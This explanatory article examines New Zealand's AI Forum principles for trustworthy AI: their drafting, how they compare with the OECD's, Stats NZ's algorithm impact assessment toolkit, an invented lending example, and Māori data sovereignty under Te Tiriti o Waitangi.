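# The AI Forum of New Zealand's Trustworthy AI in Aotearoa principles

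## Who wrote the five principles and what they say

*Trustworthy AI in Aotearoa* is a set of five voluntary principles for people who design, develop or use artificial intelligence (AI) in New Zealand (Aotearoa in Māori). The AI Forum of New Zealand, an association of companies, universities and public agencies, published them in March 2020. No regulator or court enforces the principles themselves. Technology companies, governments, campaign groups and international bodies had already spent several years publishing short lists of values for AI. Researchers at Harvard University's Berkman Klein Center had catalogued more than 32 of these lists by the time the AI Forum published *Towards Our Intelligent Future* (2019), a long report on AI in New Zealand. The lists share many themes, so the New Zealand one differs mainly in its exact wording, including how much it leaves to the judgement of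 whoever applies it.

### The AI Forum and its working group

The AI Forum is a not-for-profit association that started in 2017. Its members fund it and appoint its Executive Council. Annual fees depend on a member's global revenue. A young start-up pays NZ$200, and a ministry or university pays NZ$9,000. Membership tripled to 144 organisations in the year to September 2019.

Large technology vendors have long been closely involved in the Forum. Google and Microsoft were principal partners in the 2019 report, together with the government's business ministry, the bank ANZ, the insurer IAG and the telecoms company Spark. *AI and our Human world*, by the Forum's executive director, Newman (2026), lists an Executive Council with people from Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, as well as the national statistics agency, two universities and two Māori tribal groups. The principles describe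 the Forum as a "neutral, professional and inclusive group". "Neutral" is generous for an association with so many sellers and buyers of AI in it, though the Forum also has government departments among its members, so it is not quite a trade lobby.

The principles came from one of the Forum's volunteer working groups. The Forum's first major report, published in 2018, recommended setting up a group on AI ethics and society. That June, the AI Forum (2018) asked people to sign up for six groups, including one on law, ethics and society. Reid (2018) reported in *AI Forum Working Groups Underway* that the groups held their first summit on 14 September. The University of Otago named two of its academics, Alistair Knott and Michael Winikoff, as members of the law, ethics and society group.

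Frith Tweedie and Sean Welsh led that group when the principles appeared. Tweedie was Head of Digital Law at EY Law, had more than 18 years' experience in privacy and technology law, and had joined the Forum's Executive Council in December 2019. Welsh, of the University of Canterbury, held a doctorate in philosophy, had written books on ethics in robotics and AI, and was working on an education start-up.

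Who drafted the principles is slightly less clear. In a later profile, *Frith Tweedie*, the International Association of Privacy Professionals credits Tweedie with drafting them while she chaired the group. In the AI Forum's *Trustworthy AI in Aotearoa* (2020), the co-leads thank Grace Abbott "for drafting and research". The two accounts are compatible, since a lead author can have help with a draft, but only the acknowledgement dates from the time. Neither shows how much of the text Welsh wrote. The co-leads also thank Knott, Val O'Reilly and Alastair Farr for editorial suggestions, and Reza Jarral, Lisa Chapman and other members for discussions.

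The cover gives only the month, but the AI Forum's news archive dates the release to 4 March 2020. Williams (2020), in *AI Forum releases guidelines on development and use of AI*, covered it for the trade press two days later. Work had begun by September 2019, when the Forum's chair mentioned the development of "practical ethical and legal principles". In *Let’s fall in love*, an AI Forum newsletter dated 14 February 2020, the then executive director, Emma Naji, told readers that the group had written the principles and that the Forum would publish them shortly, with events to follow. Naji invited readers to help design the Forum's next conference, but not to comment on the principles. No public draft or record of a consultation has come to light. As far as the record shows, outside influence on the wording came through membership of the group and a handful of named readers.

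### Aims, sources and the place of law

The working group said it wanted to start a conversation about ethics and law in AI, get people to deal with such issues early in a project, and prepare for more detailed, practical guidance. It called the principles a first step and hoped that follow-up guidelines would set out what organisations should plan, do and review at each stage of an AI system's life. In the press release on Scoop, *Steps To Building Trustworthy AI In Aotearoa*, Naji said the Forum had wanted to avoid "a long list that leaves people feeling intimidated".

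Because the text is brief, it leaves out worked examples, thresholds and a definition of AI. An organisation with an old statistical scoring model therefore has to decide for itself whether the principles apply. The group left some of this out deliberately. It wrote that nobody could reduce the issues to a "tick-box" exercise, and it meant the principles as something to consult when a hard question came up.

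For content, the group drew on common themes in published principles and named five international texts:

- the Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body to which New Zealand belongs
- the European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, from April 2019
- the "iTech Principles", from the technology lawyers' association ITechLaw
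- the Montréal Declaration, which came out of the University of Montreal
- Singapore's proposed Model AI Governance Framework, from January 2019

The group said it wanted to distil these texts into something more accessible and more relevant to New Zealand. It did not say which idea came from which text.

The group criticised many other lists of principles for dealing only with ethics, which it said may leave readers thinking that AI operates in a legal vacuum. It wrote that consumer protection, privacy, liability, intellectual property and human rights law all apply to AI as they do to any other technology, and that following the principles is no substitute for obeying those laws. It singled out human rights law as an existing framework of values with international legitimacy. Naji said in the press release that the laws apply, "but people tend to forget that in the face of AI".

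The 2019 report had already taken this position, in a section on law to which Tweedie contributed. That section also shows how much the statement leaves open, because it was unclear in places how existing law applied. No court had yet tested whether New Zealand's consumer statutes protect people adequately when algorithms make recommendations or purchases. The contributors also thought Parliament might have to clarify whether the developer, the manufacturer or the owner is liable when an autonomous system causes damage.

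The group was frank about the limits of self-regulation, even though the AI Forum depends on its members' fees. It wrote that ethical principles may fill a gap where the law is incomplete or out of date, but do not replace "democratically-mandated rules backed up by the force of law". It added that public agencies owe more scrutiny, transparency and protection of human rights than the law then required of businesses. The group said that government regulation has an important role, but it did not ask for any particular statute or specify what the regulation should contain.

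### The five principles

The duties fall on "AI stakeholders", the group's term for designers, developers and users of AI systems, public or private. The term leaves out some people who are stakeholders in the ordinary sense, such as a person whose loan application an AI system turns down. The Forum treats that person as someone to protect, and the bank and the firm that built the software as the stakeholders. The term covers a company that trains a model, a retailer that buys a chatbot built on that model and, on a literal reading, the customer who types into the chatbot. The group did not divide the duties among them, so on paper a buyer with no access to a product's inner workings has the same duties as its maker.

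Under the first principle, **fairness and justice**, AI stakeholders "must respect" the applicable law in New Zealand and other relevant countries, human rights under domestic and international law, and the rights of Māori in Te Tiriti o Waitangi, the Māori-language text of the 1840 agreement between Māori chiefs and the British Crown. They must also respect equality, fairness, and democratic values such as elections and informed public debate. Equality and fairness require them not to let AI "unjustly harm, exclude, disempower or discriminate against" any person or group.

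The first item only reminds companies to obey laws that already bind them. The later items go further. For example, it is hard to think of a statute that requires private firms, in general terms, to respect informed public debate. A maker of recommendation software that took this seriously would have a new issue to consider.

Much then depends on the word "unjustly". A credit model exists to exclude some applicants, which the wording allows if the reasons are good. But the group gave no test of a good reason, even though a Forum report had urged six months earlier that policy should spell out which concepts of fairness the government supports. Those concepts can conflict. Suppose that two groups of borrowers repay at different rates. A lender can approve both groups at the same rate, or it can give good payers the same chance of approval in either group, and do the same for bad payers. It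 cannot do both unless its model does no better than chance. A lender that chose either approach could say that it complies with the first principle.

Taken literally, **Reliability, security and privacy** is the most demanding of the five principles. It says AI stakeholders "must ensure" that systems and their data are reliable, accurate and secure, and that individuals' privacy is safe throughout the system's life cycle. The sentence does not soften this duty with a word like "reasonable" or "appropriate". Every system that learns from data makes some errors, so a duty to ensure accuracy is meaningful only once someone sets an acceptable error rate, and the text does not give one or say who should. Stakeholders must also identify and manage potential risks on an ongoing basis. This is probably the principle's main practical requirement, because an organisation can keep checking a system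 after launch even though nobody can promise that it will be faultless.

The **transparency** principle switches from "must" to "should", and its subject is no longer people but the operation and impacts of an AI system. These should be "transparent, traceable, auditable and generally explainable", but the group did not specify to whom, or who should make them so. The system need only be "generally" explainable, and only "to a degree appropriate to its use and potential risk profile". (On a generous reading, the second qualifier covers all four adjectives.) A sliding scale makes sense, since few people need to know why a music service picked a song, but the organisation that owes the explanation also rates its own risk.

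The end of the sentence gives this substance by stating a purpose, which is that outcomes should be open to understanding and challenge, particularly where they relate to people. An outsider can check whether an explanation meets that purpose. If a person whom a system has turned down cannot work out what to dispute, the explanation fell short, even if the organisation had judged it appropriate. The principle also went beyond the law of the time. According to the 2019 report, the privacy bill then before Parliament included neither a requirement of algorithmic transparency nor a right to object to automated decisions.

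Under **Human oversight and accountability**, AI stakeholders should keep "an appropriate level of human oversight" of systems and their outputs, which could mean anything from a person approving each decision to one reading a monthly report. The principle also contains the document's only condition on deployment, that technologies "capable of harming individuals or groups" should not be used until stakeholders "have determined appropriate accountability and liability".

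The condition applies widely, because almost any system that affects people can harm someone, but it requires an organisation only to settle beforehand who answers for the harm. The organisation does not have to reduce the harm, tell anyone about it or hold back a system that is too dangerous. Even so, this may be the most useful of the five sentences for a manager, who can easily check whether a project team has named someone responsible and has a contract clause. If the law on liability was as unsettled as the 2019 report described, an agreement between supplier and customer could settle some questions of liability that legislation had not. However, such an agreement binds only the people who sign it, and an injured member of the public is usually not among them.

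**Wellbeing**, the last principle, is the only one devoted to doing good with AI, and it is by far the least demanding. AI stakeholders should use their work on AI to further the wellbeing of New Zealand's people and environment, but only "where appropriate" and "as much as possible". The examples include health, education, employment, sustainability, diversity, inclusion and recognition of the values of Te Ao Māori, the Māori world view. An organisation that does nothing to follow this principle can say that acting was not appropriate or not possible, and critics would find little in the text to dispute that.

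The language weakens from the first principle to the fifth, from "must" to "should" and then to a "should" with two qualifications that let an organisation avoid it. The group did not explain this, and some of it may be drafting habit. But the firm wording is mostly on legality, human rights and privacy, where the law was already firm. The loosest wording applies where an organisation would have to spend money to benefit others and no law requires it to. The Forum attached no sign-up list, reporting duty or complaints process to any of the principles, so even "must" expresses only how strongly the group felt.

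### The principles beside the OECD's five

Of the five sources, the OECD's Recommendation is the closest comparison, because it also has five principles for those who build and run AI. The OECD (2019) adopted it at a ministerial meeting on 22–23 May 2019, ten months before the Forum published. The OECD describes its *AI principles* as the first intergovernmental standard on AI. Nearly everything in them also appears in the Forum's text, though often in a different place.

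| OECD principle (2019) | Where the Forum put it | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Inclusive growth, sustainable development and wellbeing | 5. Wellbeing | First place becomes last; growth drops out; Te Ao Māori comes in |
| 2. Human-centred values and fairness | 1. Fairness and justice | "Should" becomes "must"; privacy and human oversight move elsewhere; Te Tiriti comes in |
| 3. Transparency and explainability | 3. Transparency | Little change; traceability and auditing come in |
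| 4. Robustness, security and safety | 2. Reliability, security and privacy | Privacy replaces safety in the heading |
| 5. Accountability | 4. Human oversight and accountability | Oversight joins it; the condition on deployment is new |

The Forum's working group's largest rearrangement of the OECD's principles was to move privacy and human control into headings. The OECD lists both inside its second principle, privacy as one value among many and human control as an example of a safeguard. The OECD's *Revised Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an update five years after the original, left them there. The working group may have followed the European Commission's guidelines, which treat human agency and oversight as one requirement and privacy and data governance as another, but this is a guess based on the resemblance. The change is an improvement for a reader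 with one page to absorb, because a small firm is more likely to notice a duty in a heading than in the middle of a list.

The OECD calls for AI systems to be robust, secure and safe throughout their life cycle, but the word "safe" does not appear in the Forum's five principles. They do mention harm, both as something to avoid inflicting unjustly and as the trigger for settling liability, and the word "reliable" in the second principle could be read to include safety. But a system can reliably do what its makers intended and still be dangerous, and the second principle does not directly address that case.

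The OECD uses "should" throughout, so the Forum's two uses of "must" are its own. The Forum's qualifier "appropriate" has a precedent in the OECD text, which asks for safeguards that suit the context and adds that they should be consistent with the state of the art. On accountability, the Forum's text is vaguer in one respect, because it does not tie each party's responsibility to its role as the OECD does. The OECD also uses "stakeholders" for everyone whom AI involves or affects, and "AI actors" for those who build and run the systems. The Forum loses this distinction by using "stakeholders" for the narrower group.

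The principles' references to Te Tiriti o Waitangi, Te Ao Māori and elections have no counterpart in the OECD's text, although it refers to democratic values in general.

The OECD also attached five recommendations for policymakers to its five principles. The Forum's group instead asked the government only to work out what the extra legal duties of public agencies mean when those agencies use AI, and it offered the Forum's help.

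## How an organisation can apply the principles to an AI project

An organisation that wants to apply the principles to a project has two main aids: a website that the AI Forum built for all kinds of organisations, and an assessment toolkit that the national statistics agency, Stats NZ, published for government. The toolkit is more useful for a single project, even for a company. The Forum has not published the stage-by-stage guidelines that its working group hoped for in 2020.

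### The Forum's AI Governance website

The Forum launched the AI Governance website on 1 November 2023 with Callaghan Innovation, the government's innovation agency. Callaghan Innovation's *New website brings together latest thinking on AI governance* (2023) describes a free, curated set of frameworks and tools that the Forum would keep adding to. It also mentions research on 200 companies, in which more than half of business leaders used some form of AI at work but few had thought much about how to govern it.

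The AI Forum relaunched the site in October 2025. On the new home page, *Empowering Organisations for Inclusive & Responsible AI Adoption in Aotearoa New Zealand*, it acknowledges that organisations often feel overwhelmed by the choice of frameworks and that many frameworks offer principles without clear steps. It therefore grouped the new site's advice into three "pathways".

The AI Forum's *AI Ready Pathway* is for organisations that are just starting. Under it, they put someone in charge of AI governance, write a policy and a one-page statement of their own AI principles, and decide how much risk they will accept. They also list the AI systems they use, assess the risks, train staff and decide where a person must oversee each system.

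Organisations with some experience move on to the AI Forum's *AI Smart Pathway*. They match their controls to each system's risk, set approval gates, and add AI terms to their procurement and contract templates. They keep standard records of how systems reach decisions and tell the public about important uses of AI. They also monitor performance, with agreed triggers for retraining a system or rolling it back.

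The AI Forum's *AI Trusted Pathway* is for organisations that might seek certification against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. These organisations keep records that an auditor could use and a register of new kinds of AI use, and they measure how well their governance works. They also give users explanations and visible ways to appeal.

The pathways follow an organisation's maturity rather than the stages of an AI system's life. Those stages appear mainly in one practice within AI Smart, where each organisation writes its own framework to cover them, from planning to retirement. The Forum has therefore left its readers to write much of what the working group had hoped to give them.

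The order also fits the principles poorly. Appeals come in the last pathway, although the transparency principle applies to any organisation whose system affects people. A lender new to AI could complete every AI Ready practice and still give rejected applicants no way to object. Procurement comes in the middle pathway, although a beginner is more likely to buy an AI system than to build one.

The AI Forum tells organisations to choose practices by risk. Its overview of the pathways names lending as an area where AI can discriminate. It also says that high-risk systems typically need deeper evaluation or continuous monitoring, and that some should not be put into use at all. A careful lender would therefore adopt the appeals practice from AI Trusted straight away, but it would have to work this out for itself. The Forum's 2026 programme lists a toolkit called "How to Do Responsible AI Governance",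 which may offer more help.

### Stats NZ's algorithm impact assessment

Before using an algorithm, an organisation can do an algorithm impact assessment, a structured review of whom the algorithm may help or harm. Stats NZ released its assessment toolkit for government agencies in December 2023. Stats NZ's *Is this algorithm harmful?* credits the toolkit to Frith Tweedie, who was then at Simply Privacy and had co-led the Forum's working group in 2020. Alistair Knott, who had suggested edits to the principles, also commented on the toolkit. Their involvement may explain some of the toolkit's resemblance to the principles, but Tweedie designed it around the government's own Algorithm Charter.

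The process starts with Stats NZ's *Algorithm Threshold Assessment Questionnaire*, a short form with four screening questions. Two ask whether the algorithm will inform operational or policy decisions that are likely to have a "material impact" on people. The others ask whether the project involves AI that is likely to have such an impact, and whether the algorithm uses sensitive personal information. If the team answers "yes" or "unsure" to any of them, it should do the full assessment. If every answer is "no", an approver signs a statement that the algorithm is low-risk, and the assessment stops there.

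An impact is material if one could reasonably expect it to affect people's rights, opportunities or access to important services in a real and possibly harmful way. This depends more on how an organisation uses the technology than on the technology itself. Stats NZ's *Algorithm impact assessment user guide* gives the example of software that turns handwriting into text. It has no material impact when an agency digitises its archives, but it may have one when the agency scans application forms, because people whose handwriting it reads badly could miss out on a service. An old statistical scoring model can also have a material impact, even if nobody calls it AI.

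The team then completes Stats NZ's *Algorithm Impact Assessment (AIA) Questionnaire*, which has twelve sections. Stats NZ wants people from several disciplines to contribute from early in the project. The team describes the best and worst cases, including the likely headline if things go wrong, and says who would be accountable. Later sections cover data, bias, suppliers, testing, security and explanations. Under the Stats NZ guide, teams should record any question they cannot answer and treat the gap as part of the risk.

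Next, someone who understands risk summarises the answers in a report. They use the template in Stats NZ's *Algorithm impact assessment report* (2023) to rate each harm twice, once without controls and once with the proposed ones. Each rating combines the harm's likelihood over 12 months with its impact. In the template's example, an agency has trained a recruitment algorithm on data about its past and present employees, so the algorithm may favour similar people. The risk of discrimination is rated high at first, and very low once the agency has retrained the algorithm on more representative data and added checks for bias.

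An organisation should adapt the rating table before using it. The lowest level of likelihood, "rare", covers anything below 20% a year, and the highest level of impact includes death. The table rates that combination as "low", a level of harm that is acceptable under the template. An organisation that followed the table literally could therefore accept a one-in-six chance that a system causes a death within a year. Stats NZ tells agencies to adapt the ratings to their own appetite for risk, and this rating is a good place to start.

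Finally, a decision maker approves the project, approves it with conditions or declines it. An executive sponsor, listed on the form as the person accountable, also signs to record whether they support going ahead. The template has no rule for resolving disagreements between the two. Stats NZ says that completing the paperwork does not make an algorithm acceptable, and that people with authority still have to decide.

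A company could borrow most of this. The threshold form needs almost no changes, and the questions about suppliers suit any business that buys its AI. The company would have to replace the references to the Charter and to public law. It would also have to set up its own appeals process, because the guide assumes that citizens can challenge the decisions of government agencies and are entitled to reasons under a statute that a company's customers cannot rely on.

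An organisation would also have no example to follow, because no agency had published a completed assessment as of late 2025, according to Bocacao, Knott and Lensen in *Re-Engineering New Zealand Government Guidance for Trustworthy AI System Delivery*. The chapter *The Algorithm Charter has yet to develop into the world-class framework* calls the toolkit the strongest AI guidance that the government maintains, but says it needs a review. The toolkit is dated in that its questions are mostly about decisions and predictions, so a company using AI agents that send messages or spend money should add questions about what the agents may do without permission.

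The toolkit's questions cover the Forum's five principles unevenly:

| Forum principle | Closest questions in the toolkit | What a reviewer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness and justice | Law (4.7), partnership with Māori (5), unfair outcomes (8) | A definition of fairness for the project, and a list of possible unfair outcomes |
| Reliability, security and privacy | Data (6), privacy (7), testing and monitoring (9.7–9.8), security (10) | Error rates, test results and a monitoring plan |
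| Transparency | Audit (4.4), appeals (4.8), explanations (12) | What affected people and the public will learn, and when |
| Human oversight and accountability | Accountability (4.2), human review (4.5), over-reliance on the system (4.6) | A named person and a description of the review |
| Wellbeing | Benefits (2.4), best case (3.1) | A description of the benefits, with no rating |

Wellbeing, the fifth principle, is the one with the least procedure for applying it. The team describes who will benefit and how likely this is, but nobody rates the benefits as they rate the harms, and approval requires no minimum benefit. The questionnaire has no question about the environment, which the Forum's principle mentions. The Forum's own site offers a little more, since AI Trusted includes a report on environmental impacts. These gaps are understandable in a process meant to catch harm, but an organisation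 that takes the wellbeing principle seriously will have to devise its own test.

### An invented example: a lender's credit model

Suppose a lender buys a model to decide who gets a personal loan (the lender and all figures here are invented). In one year, the lender receives applications from 8,000 people who would have repaid. The model wrongly declines 60 of the 1,000 who are Māori (6%) and 210 of the other 7,000 (3%). Of these 270 people, one in ten appeals successfully, so 243 wrong refusals stand.

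The threshold form would require a full assessment of this project, whatever the team thought about its impact, because Stats NZ counts a person's financial position as sensitive information.

Under the fairness principle, the lender has to ask whether it is unjust that creditworthy Māori applicants are twice as likely to be wrongly refused. The principle sets no threshold for unjust harm, and neither does Stats NZ, which tells each team to define fairness for its own project. Equal error rates, though a natural definition, are not enough on their own, because the lender could equalise the rates by wrongly declining 420 of the other applicants, which would harm 210 more people and help nobody.

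A more informative question is what else the lender tried. The Stats NZ guide warns that a postcode can act as a proxy for race. If removing postcodes would bring the Māori error rate down to 3% at little cost, and the lender kept them anyway, the 30 extra refusals would be hard to defend as just. Whether the gap is discrimination under the Human Rights Act 1993 is a separate question that a lawyer would need to consider.

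A reviewer should also ask where the error rates came from. The lender never finds out whether the people it declined would have repaid, so it has to estimate this, perhaps by lending to a small random sample of people the model would decline. To check for bias, it also has to collect sensitive information about which applicants are Māori. Error rates based on small numbers can be misleading. A lender that wrongly declined 6 of 100 Māori applicants and 21 of 700 others would have the same percentages, but the gap could plausibly be due to chance. With ten times as many people, chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

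The second principle requires accuracy, and a supplier could truthfully say the model is right about almost 97% of creditworthy applicants. But that figure does not show the gap between the groups, and it leaves out the people who got a loan they could not repay. If the lender approves more borderline applicants, it will wrongly decline fewer people but make more bad loans, which can hurt borrowers too. The principle includes no rule for weighing one error against the other. The reviewer should ask for both error rates, broken down by group and measured on data the developers did not use for training. The lender should also explain who chose the cut-off score and why, where the training data came from, and what error rate would make it withdraw the model. The reviewer would also want the separate privacy impact assessment.

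Transparency depends largely on the refusal letter. The statement "your score was below our threshold" is true but useless to someone who wants to object. An applicant who is told that the model treated their income as irregular because of a recent change of employer can send payslips. The reviewer should read real letters and ideally watch a few applicants try to work out from them what they could dispute.

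The appeal figures need a breakdown by group too, because the overall success rate of one in ten doesn't show whether appeals narrowed or widened the gap. If all 27 successful appeals came from Māori applicants, the rate of wrong refusals still standing would be 3.3% for Māori and 3% for others, and appeals would have almost closed the gap. If all 27 came from the other group, the rates would be 6% for Māori and 2.6% for others, and appeals would have widened it.

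The lender could meet the Forum's oversight and accountability condition for deployment by naming an executive and agreeing with its supplier who pays for which errors, and still leave the 243 refusals in place. It would learn more from how many refusals its reviewers see in a day, what information they have besides the score, and how often they overturn the model's decisions. The lender could also slip some known errors into the reviewers' work and count how many they catch.

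To assess wellbeing, the reviewer needs to know how applicants fared before the lender bought the model. Suppose that loan officers used to decline 8% of creditworthy Māori applicants and 5% of other creditworthy applicants. The model would then have lowered the rate for both groups but left the gap at three percentage points. The lender could reasonably call that progress, but a Māori applicant could also reasonably object that the system still treats Māori worse than others. The five principles do not say whether to compare a system with the old process or with a fair one.

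With the Stats NZ report, the lender would at least have to decide how serious wrong refusals are. They are almost certain to happen within a year. If the report's author decides that they cause "difficulty accessing services", the impact is moderate and the risk is high, which the lender can accept with suitable controls and a formal sign-off. If the author chooses "inability to access services", the risk is critical, and nobody can accept it under the template. The launch could therefore depend on whether wrongly refused applicants can borrow elsewhere, which the lender should find out before anyone chooses a rating.

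### Where application goes wrong

Nobody can say how often each kind of failure happens in New Zealand, because there are no completed assessments to examine. But the guidance points to several kinds, and an outsider can look for the signs they leave.

One mistake is to assess a system after buying it, when the organisation has lost most of its bargaining power and the assessment can do little except describe the purchase. Before signing, the organisation could still have chosen another supplier. The clearest sign of this mistake is a contract dated before the threshold form. Other signs are a contract without audit rights and answers about the supplier's training data that amount to "not disclosed". Stats NZ concedes that many suppliers will refuse to share this information and that an agency may lack the bargaining power to insist. In such cases it suggests extra work on finding and reducing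 harms, and it says that agencies remain responsible for harm from systems they buy.

Human review fails when the reviewer can only confirm what the system has decided. The AI Forum's *Define Human Oversight Points* says that oversight has to be "active and empowered, not symbolic", and that reviewers need the knowledge and authority to intervene. Formal authority may not be enough, because people tend to trust automated results too much. The Stats NZ guide describes a case in Detroit where a facial recognition system wrongly matched a woman who was eight months pregnant to footage of a carjacking suspect. A human analyst confirmed the match, and police arrested her.

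The Ministry for Regulation's *AI Guidance Organisational integration is key* recommends making reviewers question outputs, and periodically checking how they work with the AI as well as how the AI performs. If a reviewer almost never overturns a decision, the model may be excellent or the reviewer may have stopped checking its outputs. In the lender's case, the 270 wrong refusals would rule out an excellent model. Other warning signs are reviews that take a few seconds, and staff needing a manager's permission to disagree with the system but not to agree with it.

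Explanations fail when nobody can use them to challenge a decision. Typical signs are identical letters to people in different situations, technical descriptions of the model with nothing about the individual case, and appeals that go back to the same model with the same data. A low number of appeals does not prove that customers are satisfied, because they may be unable to tell what went wrong or where to complain. The AI Forum's *Prepare for Assurance and Accountability Demands* warns that organisations need evidence for what they claim about their governance. For explanations, the best evidence would be a few decisions that the organisation reversed because a customer understood the explanation and showed that the decision was wrong.

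## Te Tiriti o Waitangi and Māori interests in the principles

The AI Forum's 2020 document refers to Māori in three places, in fewer than 30 words altogether. These references do more than any other wording to make the principles specific to New Zealand. How much a company must do to follow them depends on what Te Tiriti o Waitangi promised and whom it binds.

### Te Tiriti and the Crown

Most of the chiefs who signed the Treaty of Waitangi in 1840 signed the Māori text, which differs from the English one mainly on authority. In the first article, the chiefs gave the Crown sovereignty in the English text but *kāwanatanga*, usually translated as government or governorship, in the Māori text. The second article of the English text guarantees Māori possession of their lands, forests and fisheries, while the Māori text guarantees *tino rangatiratanga*, or full chiefly authority, over lands,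 villages and everything Māori treasure (*taonga*). The third article promises Māori the rights of British subjects. Stats NZ's guide to algorithm impact assessment also lists a fourth article, based on a spoken assurance, on the protection of Māori customs and beliefs.

Māori kept their property but came under the Crown's rule in the English text, while in the Māori text they also kept their own authority, tino rangatiratanga. The Waitangi Tribunal, a standing commission that inquires into Māori claims against the Crown, concluded in 2014 that the chiefs who signed in 1840 had not ceded sovereignty. The Forum cites Te Tiriti rather than the English Treaty, so its wording covers tino rangatiratanga.

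The duties under Te Tiriti fall chiefly on the Crown because the Crown made the promises. New Zealand courts have traditionally enforced these duties only where a statute refers to them, but they now apply more widely. According to the Human Rights Commission's *AI and Digital Technologies* (2026), the High Court held in *Te Pou Matakana v Attorney-General* (2021) that public bodies must use their statutory powers consistently with Te Tiriti even if the statute does not mention it. The case was about government health data for a Māori Covid-19 vaccination campaign.

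Banks and software companies were not parties to Te Tiriti in 1840 and rarely exercise statutory powers, so it does not bind them as it binds a government agency. The Commission gives the government the primary responsibility for putting Te Tiriti into effect. It asks companies mainly for human rights due diligence, which means finding and reducing the harms their technology may cause. In one passage it also mentions obligations that Te Tiriti places on the private sector, but does not specify them there.

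### What the three references add

The strongest reference is in the first principle, under which designers, developers and users of AI "must respect" the rights of Māori in Te Tiriti. The same principle separately requires them to respect applicable law, so this item would be redundant if it covered only existing legal duties. Private firms that adopt the principles voluntarily take on a duty that the law places chiefly on the Crown. Nobody could enforce that duty in court, but a tribe could hold those firms to it in negotiations or in public.

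The Forum did not explain what respect involves for a firm, so the principle does not settle whether a company must ask Māori before training a speech model on recordings in te reo Māori, the Māori language. The Human Rights Commission reports that OpenAI trained its Whisper model partly on such recordings from the open web, including some from tribal broadcasters, without the speakers' consent. Developers cannot meaningfully remove individual recordings from a model after training. If the language is a taonga over which Māori hold authority, a company that respects Te Tiriti should ask first. A company's lawyer could reply that the Crown, not companies, guaranteed that authority to the chiefs, and that copying a public recording takes nothing from anyone's authority.

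Asking first is feasible. The Commission describes a tribal research project at Waikato University that built a synthetic voice in the Waikato-Maniapoto dialect from one person's speech. A company with government contracts wanted to use the voice to read mathematics resources aloud to schoolchildren. The project agreed to license it for mathematics only, in return for a payment to be shared with the speakers.

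The second reference is in the principle on wellbeing, where "recognition of the unique values of Te Ao Māori" comes last in a list of seven areas that AI might benefit. This principle is so heavily qualified that a firm can comply by doing very little. Recognising someone's values is also much less than recognising their authority. A firm that wanted to act on the principle would first have to find out whose values to recognise because, as Stats NZ points out, there are many Māori world views.

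The Forum makes the third reference outside the principles, in its introductory remarks on the role of government, which it says has "obligations under Te Tiriti o Waitangi". The Forum correctly puts the main responsibility on the Crown, but it doesn't ask any agency to do anything new.

The acknowledgements contain little information about Māori involvement in the drafting. They mention no Māori organisation or consultation with *iwi* (tribes), and they give no tribal affiliation for anyone they name. They do not show whether any of the contributors were Māori.

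### What is missing, and what others ask for

The largest gap in the principles is Māori data sovereignty, the claim that Māori should govern data that is about them or comes from them. Under the definitions in Stats NZ's guide, such data belongs collectively to families, sub-tribes or tribes, and anonymising it does not end their connection to it. The Forum's second principle protects only the privacy of individuals.

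*Māori Perspectives on Trust and Automated Decision-Making* (West, Wilson and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of the difference. New Zealand police had a programme to test wastewater for methamphetamine and other drugs. The results identify no individuals, so the programme complies with privacy law, but they describe whole communities and can extend police surveillance of them. A company could similarly use anonymous data to profile a mostly Māori suburb without breaching the second principle. The first principle forbids unjust harm to groups, so it might rule out the worst uses, but it would still give the suburb no say over the data.

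Iwi leaders have gone much further. In October 2025 Te Kāhui Raraunga, the working arm of the Data Iwi Leaders Group, published a framework for governing AI. The Human Rights Commission lists four of its principles:

- free, prior and informed consent for all use of Māori data
- recognition of collective privacy as well as individual privacy
- Māori authority over the data wherever anyone stores or processes it
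- no generative AI tools built on Māori data without Māori involvement

Taken literally, the last of these would rule out most large language models, because developers train them on vast amounts of web text that is bound to include some Māori data. Controlling storage is also hard, even for tribes. In a 2025 lecture, the Māori data ethicist Karaitiana Taiuru reported that 62 of 85 tribal internet domains had both email and web content hosted overseas.

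The Commission calls Māori data sovereignty "foundational" but expects it to vary in practice. Experts told it that organisations should start by classifying data by sensitivity. An organisation using identifiable Māori patient records in a clinical tool would then have heavier duties than one training a public system on openly available text with some te reo in it. This seems more workable than one rule for everything, but it leaves open who classifies the data, and Māori gain little if the organisation does it alone.

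The Forum's principles also give Māori no part in decisions about a system. In a Te Kotahi Research Institute study for the government's Digital Council, West and colleagues show why this matters using RoC\*RoI, a model that the Department of Corrections built from the histories of more than 130,000 offenders to predict reconviction. The model gave Māori a higher risk score for their ethnicity alone, and the scores informed sentencing reports and parole. Tom Hemopo took a claim to the Waitangi Tribunal on behalf of the tribe Ngāti Kahungunu, and in 2004 the department set the weight on ethnicity to zero.

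The model stayed as accurate as before because other variables that correlate with ethnicity compensated for the change. The Tribunal thought the change answered most of Hemopo's original concerns. West and colleagues think it only hid the problem and made the model harder to audit. They also cite tests in which Hemopo found that Māori still scored higher than others with otherwise identical details. That result is hard to reconcile with a weight of zero for ethnicity, but the point about proxies does not depend on it. Either side could cite the Forum's first principle, since it forbids only unjust discrimination. Māori experts with a real say in the design could have asked earlier whether reconviction rates partly measure how police and courts treat Māori.

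In October 2020, West and colleagues brought together Māori researchers, practitioners and community members to discuss automated decision-making. Some participants objected to the question of how to increase Māori trust. One argued that if trust means accepting vulnerability, nobody could reasonably expect Māori to trust the government's automated decisions. This objection is a problem for *Trustworthy AI in Aotearoa*, in which the Forum hoped that its principles would make the public more likely to trust AI. The study's six recommendations, which are mostly about power and capability, include Māori participation when institutions assess their own algorithms, partnership in governing projects, tests of whether algorithms are equitable, and more Māori with data skills.

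Stats NZ's toolkit, which came three years later, has a section of questions on partnership with Māori. A team finds out what its agency has already learnt from Māori, analyses how Te Tiriti applies, and considers whether to design the system jointly and share decisions. It then examines the Māori data involved and whether the algorithm will improve outcomes for Māori. Stats NZ tells agencies to engage early but not to add to the "overwhelming demand" on tribes for consultation. A refusal may only mean that people are busy with other government requests.

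A company could use most of these questions too. The lender in the earlier example could calculate, without speaking to any Māori applicants, that it wrongly refused them twice as often. But it might need to speak to them to learn that, say, its model incorrectly assesses income that an extended family shares.

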